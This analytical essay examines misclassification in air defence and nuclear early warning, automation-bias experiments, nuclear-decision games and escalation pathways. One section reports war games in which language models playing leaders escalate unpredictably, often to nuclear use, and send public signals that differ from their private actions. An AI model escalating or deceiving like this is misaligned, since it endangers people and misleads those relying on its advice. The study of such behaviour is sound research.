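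Canada and Iran disagree about how long the unit had been operating, which affects how obvious the misalignment was. Canada's investigators say that it was deployed and operational for six hours. In *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, they argue that its commanders should have noticed the error, since they had very likely discussed earlier departures with the crew. Four airliners had taken off shortly before the Ukrainian flight. On Iran's timetable, the launcher was fully active for only a few minutes before that flight left, so the crew may have seen few departures or none. Both governments had an interest in the answer. Iran had reason to blame a junior soldier, and Canada, which lost 55 citizens, was preparing to seek reparations from Iran. But Iran controls the evidence that would settle the question and has not released it.

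A simple check against the civil radar picture, which was available a few miles away, could have caught the error. Every departure from the airport would have appeared on the launcher's screen rotated by the same angle, so a program comparing the two sets of tracks would have needed only one or two airliners to detect it. Better classification of the target would have been less useful, because a departing airliner's speed and climb can match those of other objects, and the target's false direction was its most alarming feature.

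| Case | What was correct | What was wrong, missing or late | Who or what misclassified the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 655 | Radar track, altitude, civil code | Misassigned Mode II reply, no answer to warnings, timetable misread | The crew, against the system's data |
| Patriots, 2003 | Presence of a target | Mode IV replies, tracks from other sensors | The software, with operators trained to trust it |
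| Flight 752 | Distance and relative motion | Compass direction, civil radar data, reply from command | The operator, using a misaligned radar |

In all three cases, someone other than the crew that fired had better information. The crew of the USS Sides had judged flight 655 correctly, the coalition's planners knew where their own fighters were, and Iran's coordination centre had cleared flight 752. A reliable connection to those people would have helped at least as much as a more accurate classifier at the weapon.

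### Recent cases

The software in these cases dates from before machine learning was common in weapons. More recent errors might involve it, but an automated system does not necessarily use AI. US Central Command said that on 22 December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg mistakenly shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The Gettysburg is an Aegis ship of the same class as the Vincennes, so automatic tracking was certainly involved, but that does not show that a machine-learning model was used or that the software was at fault. The same caution applies to news reports in March 2026 that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down US aircraft. To count either incident as an AI error, investigators would have to show what the software displayed and how the crew interpreted it, as the Vincennes recordings did.

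The February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is a different kind of case. Air defence crews classify moving objects from data that may be seconds old, while people who plan strikes on ground targets choose fixed sites from images and records that can be years out of date. Whether old data or AI contributed to the Minab strike matters a great deal for how armed forces compile and check target lists, but it has little bearing on how reliably software can recognise an attack in progress.

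### When people are too slow

Although failures like these are a reason for slower, more human decisions, some weapons arrive too fast to allow them. Crowe cited Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles to defend sending an Aegis cruiser into the Gulf. Crews could launch the missiles from the shore at a few minutes' notice, and they took only seconds to arrive. The Vincennes had two rapid-fire guns for shooting down missiles at close range. One was broken that day, and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, so it could find and follow a target by itself but could not shoot until someone released it.

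Patriot crews in 2003 had slightly more time. By the simple formula used earlier for submarine-launched missiles, a missile with a range of 150 km is in the air for about three minutes, and the radar can track it for only part of that. The Defense Science Board found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and the missiles caused no damage or deaths. Crews that discussed each target with headquarters would find it hard to match these results.

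Even these successes met with scepticism. In *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information points out that the Patriots faced only slower missiles, which were easier to hit than the Scuds that had given them so much trouble in 1991. They also couldn't handle Iraqi cruise missiles, which flew close to the ground. The panel replies to the first point that short ranges and large defended areas made the targets fairly demanding. The second point does not contradict the panel's score of nine out of nine, which covers only the ballistic missiles that the Patriots were assigned to stop.

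Hesitation has also led to deaths. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly fired two missiles at the American frigate Stark, which did not shoot back, and 37 sailors died. The Navy then clarified its rules to stress that captains did not have to wait to be fired at. A year later Fogarty listed the Stark among the reasons why Rogers fired. In effect, the Stark's missed detection had lowered the Navy's threshold for firing on an uncertain track, through both the clarified rules and officers' memory of the disaster.

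### Errors per what?

Of these three cases, only the Patriot record has enough published numbers to try calculating an error rate, and those numbers produce several different rates.

| What we divide by | Number | Mistaken shoot-downs (2) as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Targets shot at: nine missiles and two aircraft | 11 | 18% |
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Chances for one of 60 batteries to observe a sortie | up to 2.46 million | 1 in 1.23 million |

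All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The first is the chance that a target the Patriots shot at was friendly, which matters most to a commander who has just heard that a battery has fired. The second is a pilot's risk per flight. The third comes closest to a classifier's false-alarm rate but greatly understates it, because many batteries never had a given aircraft in range. The panel similarly noted that, with millions of possible observations, even a very improbable failure could kill someone.

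Two shoot-downs are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. If they were independent, two in 41,000 sorties would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700. The count includes only misidentifications that ended in a launch. Another became known because the pilot of the misidentified fighter bombed the Patriot radar in response. Nobody has published how many other aircraft the software mislabelled before an operator stepped in or the aircraft left.

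An error rate can't be estimated for the Vincennes or the Tor-M1, because investigators study shoot-downs but not the airliners that crews correctly ignored. Without a count of those airliners, three disasters in 32 years could come from a system that is nearly always right or from one that rarely has to make a difficult decision. Counting only friendly aircraft shot down also leaves out missed detections, so a battery that never fired would have a perfect record.

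### From air defence to nuclear warning

Some of these failures could recur in a nuclear warning system almost unchanged. Rogers received several matching reports that all came from one mistaken belief, and a second sensor is supposed to solve this problem of dependent errors. Planners had designed the Patriot procedures for a massed attack, then used them in a month when hostile missiles were rare, and such missiles are rarer still in nuclear warning. As with flight 752, a system can measure everything accurately and still mislead people if one setting is wrong, and a classification test would not reveal that error.

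Other features do not transfer to nuclear early warning. A ship's captain who waits too long may lose the ship, but a government whose submarines would survive a first strike loses much less by waiting. "Assume hostile" may be a defensible rule for a warship in a gunfight, but no probability of attack that a single sensor could justify would make it a defensible rule for launching nuclear missiles.

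Iranian forces had attacked 88 ships in 1987 alone, so the prior probability of an attack on an American warship was much higher than that of a nuclear attack on an ordinary day. Rogers also needed only the agreement of an admiral who had no live data of his own, whereas the conferences that follow a nuclear alarm give more people a chance to catch a mistake.

A silent trial on live data would also be easier in air defence, because there are far more ordinary flights than space launches and missile tests.

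The cases also undermine the idea that a person in the loop is a safeguard in itself. The crew of the Vincennes disregarded accurate data from their system, while the Patriot crews, following their training, accepted their system's mistakes. An instruction to trust the system more would have helped in the first case and done harm in the second, and the crews had no way of knowing at the time whether their system was right. Experiments, unlike disaster reports, can measure how often people trust a system too little or too much, the second of which is known as automation bias.

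## Experiments and war games on decisions made under warning

### Ten aircraft and a second opinion

Researchers have tested a simple version of the problem that the Vincennes and Patriot crews faced. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of military aircraft and asked whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, for *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026).

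Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the picture hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

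In this test, automation bias means dropping one's own answer to follow wrong advice from the AI. Kahn and colleagues measured it in the five easier rounds, where a careful participant could see the right answer. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Measure | West Point cadets | Public of similar age and education |
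|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed the AI when its advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is an estimate adjusted for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. The figures are 3.9 and 9.0 per cent when taken as a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. The comparison between the groups is more reliable than the rates themselves, because the overall rates of changing an answer are about twice as high in the paper's summary statistics as in its main text.

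Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training explains the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Skill could also explain it, because with only two possible answers, a score of 52 per cent is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. Adjusting for practice scores should reduce this effect, but five rounds measure skill too crudely to remove it entirely. The groups also took the test in different years, 2022 and 2025, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it.

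The paper also reports the opposite error, algorithm aversion (rejecting correct advice), in about 45 per cent of rounds in both groups, and concludes that people distrust good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. That figure is almost certainly too high. About half of the cadets' 516 rounds came with correct advice, so 229 rejections would be nearly nine in ten of those. Cadets who got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right cannot have started with that many wrong answers. The count apparently includes rounds in which participants already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

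The crew of the Vincennes misread the data from Aegis. The system could not identify types of aircraft, so they had no identification to reject. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion and mistakenly write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner.

The experiment probably understates automation bias in a warning centre. Every participant committed to an answer before hearing the advice, whereas an officer at a warning display usually sees the machine's output first. The experiment also left out errors of omission, such as missed detections in early warning, in which people do nothing because the machine has raised no alarm.

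### Confidence labels, explanations and delay

The simplest idea for making people check a machine more carefully is to tell them how far to trust it. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was labelled well tested as when it was labelled still in testing, while the label made almost no difference to the young members of the public. Kahn and colleagues read this as a sign of good judgement in the cadets.

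The cadets' behaviour was sensible given what they knew. But the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the well-tested adviser was wrong about as often as the untested one, and the label misled people who took it into account. A confidence score on a warning display would carry the same risk. Bhutia and colleagues' aircraft classifier could report 99.99 per cent confidence while being wrong about one time in eight, and an officer who trusted that number would check less in the cases where checking mattered. However, the labels in the experiment described an adviser's history, so the result may not apply to a score that changes with every alarm.

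Explanations have a mixed record. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make people engage with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation also comes from the same system as the verdict. If a classifier reports a missile because the object is bright and accelerating, but the brightness is sunlight on cloud, the explanation will accurately describe how the classifier reached the wrong verdict.

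Forcing people to slow down has shown some benefit outside the military. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think?*, asked 199 people to make meals healthier with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to wait for the advice, some had to ask for it, and others had to give their own answer first. Together, these designs reduced reliance on bad advice more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked them least. The task involved no time pressure or risk to life.

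A warning crew can wait thirty seconds when an intercontinental missile is on its way, but the same delay takes up a fifth or more of the warning time that a radar near the target gives against a glide vehicle. The wait helps only if the officer has something to look at in the meantime, such as the raw radar returns.

People check a machine's output less well when the machine has a good track record. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), in which people made more errors from over-relying on a machine when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This supports Falcone and colleagues' worry about warning software that is right every day because no attack comes. Trainers could keep officers alert by inserting simulated mistakes, but NORAD's 1979 false alarm shows the danger of putting simulated data anywhere near a live display.

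### Playing the president

Warning officers pass their assessment to a leader, who decides how to respond. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, built a virtual-reality game about that decision. They called it *The Nuclear Biscuit*, after the card that carries the president's launch codes. The player is sworn in as president, learns that missiles are approaching, and has minutes to decide whether to launch the country's land-based missiles before the incoming ones destroy them.

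According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (SGS), the players were Princeton students and Washington policy professionals who took part between September and December 2021. A later SGS seminar abstract describes one experiment and two "controlled observations". In it, Weiner and Kütt conclude that the results cast doubt on whether any president would respond to an incoming strike in the rational way American policy assumes.

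In the notes to an interview with Weiner in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles writes that two-thirds of the players launched nuclear weapons, often escalating the conflict, even when told that the warning was uncertain or might be a false alarm. Kütt told a Guardian reporter during the trials that the great majority had picked one of the three options offered. The reporter, whose account ISPR reprints as *’15 minutes to save the world’*, refused all three and ordered a strike on Russia's remaining weapons only after the first missiles had landed and the attack was beyond doubt. Players could therefore wait if they thought of it.

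Barrett and colleagues assumed that a president in an attack conference during a crisis would launch half the time on average. The headset volunteers' launch rate of two-thirds is close to that guess but supports it only weakly, because nobody dies as a result of their choices and they may launch to see what happens next. Neither Riles nor the project's own page gives the number of players.

It is also unclear whether doubt about the warning made any difference. Measuring this would require comparing players who received a firm warning with those who received a doubtful one. If both groups launched equally often, better warning data would do little to prevent a mistaken launch, because leaders would be ignoring the quality of the evidence. If the doubtful warning halved the launches, honest reporting of uncertainty would be an effective and inexpensive safeguard. The data deposit *Nuclear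 Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) contains transcripts of the sessions and interviews, scheduled for release in December 2025, which other researchers can search for an answer.

Some of the willingness to launch may have come from how the options were presented. Weiner later tested this in a separate survey experiment, which Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes. Some participants chose among nuclear options with different death tolls, while others also saw an explicit option not to launch. More people declined to launch when they saw that option, apparently because it hadn't occurred to some participants in the other group that they could refuse. Many of those who declined would otherwise have picked the option with the lowest death toll.

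Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and colleagues found a related effect in a scenario where a nuclear strike on Iran would save American troops. When participants could choose between no strike, a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and one that would kill two million, more people chose the strike that would kill 100,000 than when the researchers offered only one kind of strike. The smaller death toll looked moderate next to the larger one. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) also describes how such a comparison can make an otherwise unacceptable option seem more attractive. The participants were not responding to a warning of attack, and they were not rushed.

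Even so, the menu effect matters for early warning, because software in American command centres already presents options to leaders. A program that lists three strike options and leaves out "wait for radar" would influence the decision even if it classified everything correctly. Weiner wants the option not to launch to be as prominent, visually and in audio, as the options to launch, which would cost almost nothing.

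These experiments are still few, and most have not been repeated. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, screened more than 18,000 search results and found 256 suitable articles since the Cold War. They saw only some sign that the field was moving beyond isolated, one-off studies. The European Leadership Network (2026) has since built a prototype simulation that combines uncertain information with AI-assisted advice, which is closer to what a leader would face. It ran the simulation in a workshop for its own members, which is a good way to find problems but does little to show how often they occur.

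### Threats backed by automatic launch

If people judge warnings unreliably, a government might be tempted to remove them from the decision. It might also do so to frighten its opponents. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably destroy the country that made it. Handing the decision to a machine can make the threat easier to believe, because it removes the point at which a sensible leader would back down.

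Schwartz and Horowitz (*Out of the Loop*, 2025) tested whether threatening to let AI launch nuclear weapons automatically works. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. All participants read a vague warning first, then an explicit nuclear threat. In one version of the explicit threat, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, AI would launch a nuclear weapon automatically if Russia's early warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

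The researchers registered their predictions in advance and ran the experiment three times, with 800 members of the public in 2023, about 1,060 in 2024, and 117 members of parliament in October 2024. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under human control.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No clear effect (0.6 points) |
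| Reduced support for defying it | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Raised the perceived risk of an accidental launch | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear effect (1.6 points) |

Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automation. In the first experiment, 35 per cent of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if the vague warning was defied, compared with 56 per cent for an explicit threat. Support for defying Putin fell from 54 per cent with the vague warning to 45 per cent with the explicit threat.

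The politicians did not think a machine was more likely to launch than Putin was, yet they were less willing to test it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimates for the machine, which cannot be bargained with, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. The difference in willingness could also be due to chance, since it was only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale among 117 people, with a p-value of about 0.04.

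The second experiment, meant as a harder test, left out a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. The automated threat still seemed more credible, but its advantage in making people back down was no longer statistically significant. An override may weaken the threat by bringing back a person who might relent, but the experiment can't establish that because the two samples also differed in other ways.

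The results suggest a modest and uncertain motive for automating a launch. Participants had unusually good information, since in the scenario British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was switched on. In a real crisis, an opponent might suspect a bluff. All the participants were also on the threatened side, and nobody asked the leaders who would have to build such a system whether the added leverage was worth the risk.

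The risk of an accidental nuclear war comes from early warning. In the scenario, a radar that mistook an airliner for a strike aircraft would start a nuclear war, and nobody would have the authority to reject the report. Removing this last check on false alarms makes the threat credible. Troublingly, the members of parliament, unlike the public, saw no clear increase in the danger of an accident.

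### War games between language models

Governments could also leave people in charge and give them an AI adviser. Several researchers have explored this by having language models, the software behind chatbots, play leaders in simulated crises.

People already behave alarmingly in some of these games. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a series that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Some groups had a secret way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, and many of them used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack.

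In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an early study of language models, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of a single model play eight fictional countries, and ran the exercise with each of five models. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a country launched nuclear weapons. The study had no human players for comparison, so it could not show whether people would have done better.

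*Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compares how 214 national security experts and language models simulating their teams responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The overall pattern of choices was similar, but the models could be more aggressive, and their answers depended on which model the researchers used and how they set up the discussion. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which makes such models poor stand-ins for a particular leader.

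Both studies used models that are now obsolete. Kenneth Payne of King's College London used much newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and a version of Claude, for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He argued that earlier writers on AI and nuclear strategy could only theorise about how such systems would reason in a crisis. In his games, two models played the leaders of opposing nuclear-armed states. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action that could differ. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games.

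The skyresearch blog post *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?* points out that the study's percentages come from few games. There were 21, of which 9 were open-ended and 12 had a deadline, so the 95 per cent rate of nuclear use represents about 20 games. If we treat the games as independent, that is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 76 to nearly 100 per cent, so frequent nuclear use is a solid result for this set-up. The findings about individual models are much less certain. Claude won all three of its open-ended games, which is consistent with a true win rate as low as 29 per cent.

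GPT-5.2 won none of its three open-ended games and three of its four games with a deadline, which might mean that time pressure changes how a model behaves. This is the most interesting finding for early warning, but also one of the weakest, because it rests on so few games. If the deadline had no effect, all three wins would still fall in the deadline games about 11 per cent of the time by chance. Payne has published the scripts, so other researchers can rerun the games in much larger numbers. They could also vary the rules, since a game that rewards winning may produce more nuclear use than one whose scoring counts deaths.

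None of these studies tests whether AI can recognise an attack. The models read a written account of events, which is true within the game. They never receive radar tracks or have to judge whether five apparent missiles are sunlight reflected off clouds. How readily a model escalates in a war game may therefore not indicate how well it would classify sensor data.

A government could connect a classifier to a language model that drafts advice. A useful experiment on such a system would give the language model a doubtful warning that is false in most of the games and record whether it recommends waiting. Researchers could then give the same warning to human teams and see whether the model's advice improves or worsens their decisions.

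### What a human reviewer adds

Whether a person in the loop makes a warning more reliable depends on how often that person defers to the machine. We can roughly estimate the effect using the satellite network from the decision theory example, whose alarm implies a 9 per cent probability of attack. Suppose an officer examines separate radar data, would reach the right answer alone 90 per cent of the time, and makes errors independent of the machine's. Suppose also that the officer sometimes confirms the alarm despite disagreeing with it.

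| How often the officer gives way | False alarms rejected | Probability of attack if the officer confirms | Probability of attack if the officer rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 47% | 1% |
| 1 conflict in 10 | 81% | 32% | 1% |
| 1 conflict in 3 | 60% | 19% | 1% |
| Always | None | 9% | Never happens |

An officer who always defers to the system adds no information, since the probability of an attack is 9 per cent both before and after confirmation. Even an officer who defers in only one conflict out of ten confirms almost twice as many false alarms as one who never defers. A rejection is equally informative however often the officer defers, because it always reflects the officer's own reading of the data. Commanders should therefore give more weight to a rejection than to a confirmation. However, an officer who never defers will wrongly reject one real attack in ten.

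The aircraft experiment gives a rough idea of where people fall in the table. Wrong advice creates a conflict only for someone whose first answer was right. If participants were as accurate in the easier rounds as they were during practice, the cadets followed the wrong advice in about 1 in 9 conflicts, and the young members of the public in about 1 in 3. Classifying pictures for a few bonus points is very different from judging a nuclear alarm, and nobody knows whether fear would make officers defer more or less.

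The experiment's design also suggests a remedy. Participants answered before they saw any advice, so the researchers could tell independent judgements from those influenced by the advice. A warning centre could do the same by having one officer assess the raw data and record a verdict before the classifier's output appears. This would take some seconds and require a second display, but the commander would then know whether the officer had agreed with the classifier independently or been influenced by it.

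Separate data matter as much as a separate opinion. The officers of 1980 could phone the sensor sites, but the Patriot crews of 2003 had no second source, however willing they were to disagree. Adding more people doesn't help if they all read the same display. Similarly, if an AI adviser receives the classifier's output as text and also concludes that an attack is under way, its conclusion gives a leader no new evidence.

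People can contribute evidence that no sensor collects. Petrov doubted that an attack would involve only five missiles because of his idea of how a war would start, and an officer may know that a neighbour has announced a test or that yesterday's maintenance went badly. This adds information unless the designers have already built it into the software's prior, in which case an officer who raises it again is counting it twice.

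A president at the end of the warning chain usually has no sensor data. The president decides how bad each kind of mistake would be, which no classifier can do. Official promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons protect this decision, but they do not ensure that anyone further down the chain has checked the alarm against their own evidence.

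## Arguments about how warning errors lead to escalation

Researchers can measure how often an officer accepts a bad warning, but escalation to war depends on decisions by at least two governments and can't be rerun as an experiment. Strategists therefore rely on arguments about chains of events that could lead from a warning error to war. Most of these chains have never occurred in full. Some steps have happened several times and others are guesses, so writing out each chain step by step helps show which are which.

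Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish two ways a conflict can escalate without anyone wanting it to. In accidental escalation, a state does something it never meant to do, as India did when it fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts on purpose without realising it is crossing a line its opponent cares about. A launch on a false alarm fits neither definition well, because the leader means to fire and knows how serious that is, but wrongly believes the opponent has already attacked.

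### A false alarm and the fear of losing the missiles

1. A sensor or classifier reports an attack that is not happening.
2. The people who check the report fail to reject it before the decision time runs out.
3. The leader believes that waiting would cost the country most of its nuclear forces, or the means to give them orders.
4. The leader launches.

False alarms have happened many times, and a few reached a threat assessment conference. How much a country would lose by waiting to respond depends on its forces. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a state that doubts its ability to retaliate sees more benefit in automation and will accept more risk to get it. They cite research by Lora Saalman, who found that Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, because they doubt that their warning systems would detect a sudden American strike. If Horowitz and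 colleagues are right, the governments for which a false alarm is most dangerous may also be the most eager to install software that could cause one.

The leader's decision to launch is the step that most needs evidence. No leader has ever launched because of a false warning. The Barrett model simply assumes that the chance of a launch during a crisis averages one in two, and the virtual-reality players who launched knew that nobody would die.

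### A missed attack and a raised alert

A missed detection can also lead towards war, but more slowly.

1. Warning sensors miss a launch or report it too late. It may be only a test or a conventional missile.
2. The government finds out and concludes that it could not count on being warned of a nuclear attack.
3. It raises the alert level of its forces, disperses its missiles, or lets officers act on weaker evidence.
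4. A rival detects these measures and takes them for preparations to attack.
5. The rival raises its own alert, and the next false alarm on either side reaches leaders who already expect a war.

After failing to recognize the attack on the frigate Stark, the US Navy lowered its threshold for firing in the year before the Vincennes disaster.

Much less is known about how rivals interpret a raised alert. Perkovich (2026) gives three reasons why a government might change the posture of its nuclear forces: to prepare a launch, to show an opponent how serious the situation is, or to make the forces harder to destroy. A satellite photograph of launchers leaving their garrison is consistent with all three reasons. Software could detect the launchers sooner, but it would be no better at determining why they had moved.

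Perkovich's example comes from March 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops fought over their river border and Soviet leaders put their missile forces in the Far East on higher alert for several days. No nuclear war followed, but the fighting, rather than a warning failure, prompted the alert, and one episode cannot show how often a rival guesses wrong.

### A conventional weapon taken for a nuclear one

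1. A state deploys or fires a missile or drone of a type that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.
2. The other side's sensors and software identify the type correctly.
3. Its analysts or leaders wrongly assume that the warhead is nuclear.
4. They attack the launchers, put their own nuclear forces on alert, or fire.

In *Is It a Nuke?*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Acton (2020) argues that governments underrate the danger of confusing conventional and nuclear weapons, especially before a launch. Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* quotes his example of a war in which China deploys DF-26 missiles with conventional warheads against the United States. American intelligence mistakes them for the nuclear version and concludes that China has raised the stakes enormously. Acton says American forces might also make the opposite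 mistake and destroy Chinese nuclear weapons by attacking launchers they believed were conventional.

Classifying a missile more accurately does not show whether it carries a nuclear warhead. If a fifth of the missiles of some type are nuclear-armed, a missile correctly identified as that type has a one-in-five chance of being nuclear-armed, before anyone considers the political situation. A display that reads "nuclear-capable missile" is accurate, but a hurried officer can easily take it to mean "nuclear missile". During the Soviet alarm of 1983, Stanislav Petrov's screen showed the words "launch" and "missile strike". Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a system that reported what it had measured, a flash, would have encouraged less blind trust. The officer would need a little longer to interpret such a report.

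The assumption about the warhead has the least evidence behind it. Pakistan tracked India's stray missile in 2022 and is not known to have treated it as nuclear, but that was one missile in peacetime. Drones could become just as ambiguous. Horowitz and colleagues note that in 2012 a Russian air force general said Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. Once any country does so, its rivals will have to consider whether each large drone it flies is carrying a nuclear weapon.

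### Two automated systems answering each other

1. Country A's software misreads an exercise or a sensor fault as a hostile move, and A's forces go to a higher state of readiness.
2. Country B's software detects the change, and B's forces do the same.
3. A's software treats B's response as confirmation of its first reading.
4. The exchange continues faster than people can find out what started it.

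Whether such an exchange dies out depends on how strongly each side responds. If each answers the other's last move with one 80 per cent as large, and country A starts with a move of size 1, A's moves level off at a combined size of 1 / (1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8. If each answers with a move 10 per cent larger, A's moves grow by a factor of 1.21 every round and are nearly seven times their original size after ten rounds. Ten rounds may take days when staff officers run the exchange, which leaves time for a phone call, but software could complete them in seconds.

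The nearest historical case is VRYAN, a computer program the KGB built to compare Soviet and American strength so that Soviet leaders would know when they would need to strike first. According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to report information that matched what their leaders already believed, and the program's results reinforced those beliefs. During a NATO exercise in November 1983, Moscow allegedly put some forces on higher readiness.

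VRYAN shows that software can feed a government's own fears back to it. But only the Soviet side had such a program, and people entered its data and decided what to do with the results, so it provides no evidence of how a second machine would react. No government has said that it lets warning software change the readiness of nuclear forces without a human decision. The argument that two such systems could escalate a crisis by reacting to each other therefore rests entirely on reasoning from other kinds of automation.

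### When the sensor itself comes under attack

Many warning sensors support conventional warfare as well as nuclear deterrence, which makes them tempting targets. Strategists use the term "entanglement" for this mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear forces or their support systems. Acton (2019) points out in *For Better or for Worse* that the United States, China or Russia might attack an enemy's sensors and communications simply to gain an advantage in a conventional war, and thereby weaken the enemy's control over its nuclear weapons.

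1. An enemy strikes, jams or hacks a warning sensor, or the sensor fails for some other reason during a crisis.
2. Its owner cannot tell whether the purpose was to win a conventional battle or to hide a nuclear attack.
3. The owner assumes the worst.
4. It raises its nuclear alert, acts on what its remaining sensors report, or strikes first.

*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) describes one way warning errors can lead to escalation, "misinterpreted warning", in which the victim of a conventional operation mistakes it for preparation for a nuclear one. In the article's other new mechanism, the "damage-limitation window", a state that is losing sensors may feel pressure to act while it can still limit the damage a nuclear war would do to it, even if it has not misunderstood the operation.

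In late May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked two sites in Russia's missile-warning network, at Armavir, east of Crimea, and at Orsk, near Kazakhstan. The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* describes the Armavir attack as apparently the first of its kind. Liang (2024), in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*, reports that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of the two radars at Armavir. Images of Orsk showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar.

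Ukrainian officials said the radars at Armavir and Orsk were monitoring their drones, missiles and forces. Acton calculated from the Earth's curvature and the height of the antennas that the Armavir radar could help against ballistic missiles fired at a narrow part of southern Ukraine that includes Crimea, but would detect drones and aircraft only in unlikely conditions. Ukraine had some military reason to hit Armavir, because it had begun firing American ballistic missiles at Crimea that April, but hardly any to hit Orsk, where the radar faces Kazakhstan and covers the Middle East and western China.

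The United States officially told Ukraine that it was concerned. Carnegie Endowment's *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* (2024) explains that Russia built the radars to detect an American nuclear strike in time to launch its own weapons. Russia's nuclear doctrine at the time, which the Australian Citizens Party quotes in a partisan article, allowed the use of nuclear weapons in response to attacks on sites whose loss would undermine nuclear retaliation. Similarly, Tamburrini (2023) notes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI* that the US Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 counted attacks on warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might justify a nuclear response.

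A Russian deputy foreign minister threatened an "asymmetrical response", but no nuclear escalation followed. This is some evidence that a government can lose a warning radar without assuming that a nuclear attack has begun. The evidence is weak for a war between nuclear powers, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and the strike could have been the start of a nuclear attack only if the United States was behind it. One Russian senator, Dmitry Rogozin, suggested that Washington might have known about the operations or even directed them.

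The clearest confirmed strike on a missile-warning radar since then is Iran's attack on an American-made radar in Qatar in February 2026. According to Militarnyi's *Iran Damages U.S. Strategic AN/FPS-132 Radar in Qatar*, the Qatari defence ministry confirmed that the radar was a target. Iran said it had used a missile, though Ynet reports that a drone was more likely. The Aviationist notes that Qatar owns the radar and that other sensors overlap with its coverage. Again the attacker had no nuclear weapons, so there was no question of whether a nuclear strike would follow.

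Other recent strikes hit radars with different functions. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones Struck Three Radar Stations That Provided Air Defense* (2026) describes an attack in Russia's Leningrad region, and Militarnyi's *Iran Destroys Patriot Radar in Bahrain, U.S. Officials Acknowledge Loss* (2026) dates the radar's loss to 21 November. Small Wars Journal's *The American Military Base* (2026) summarises a Washington Post review of satellite images that found at least 228 damaged structures or systems, including radars, at 15 US facilities in the Middle East.

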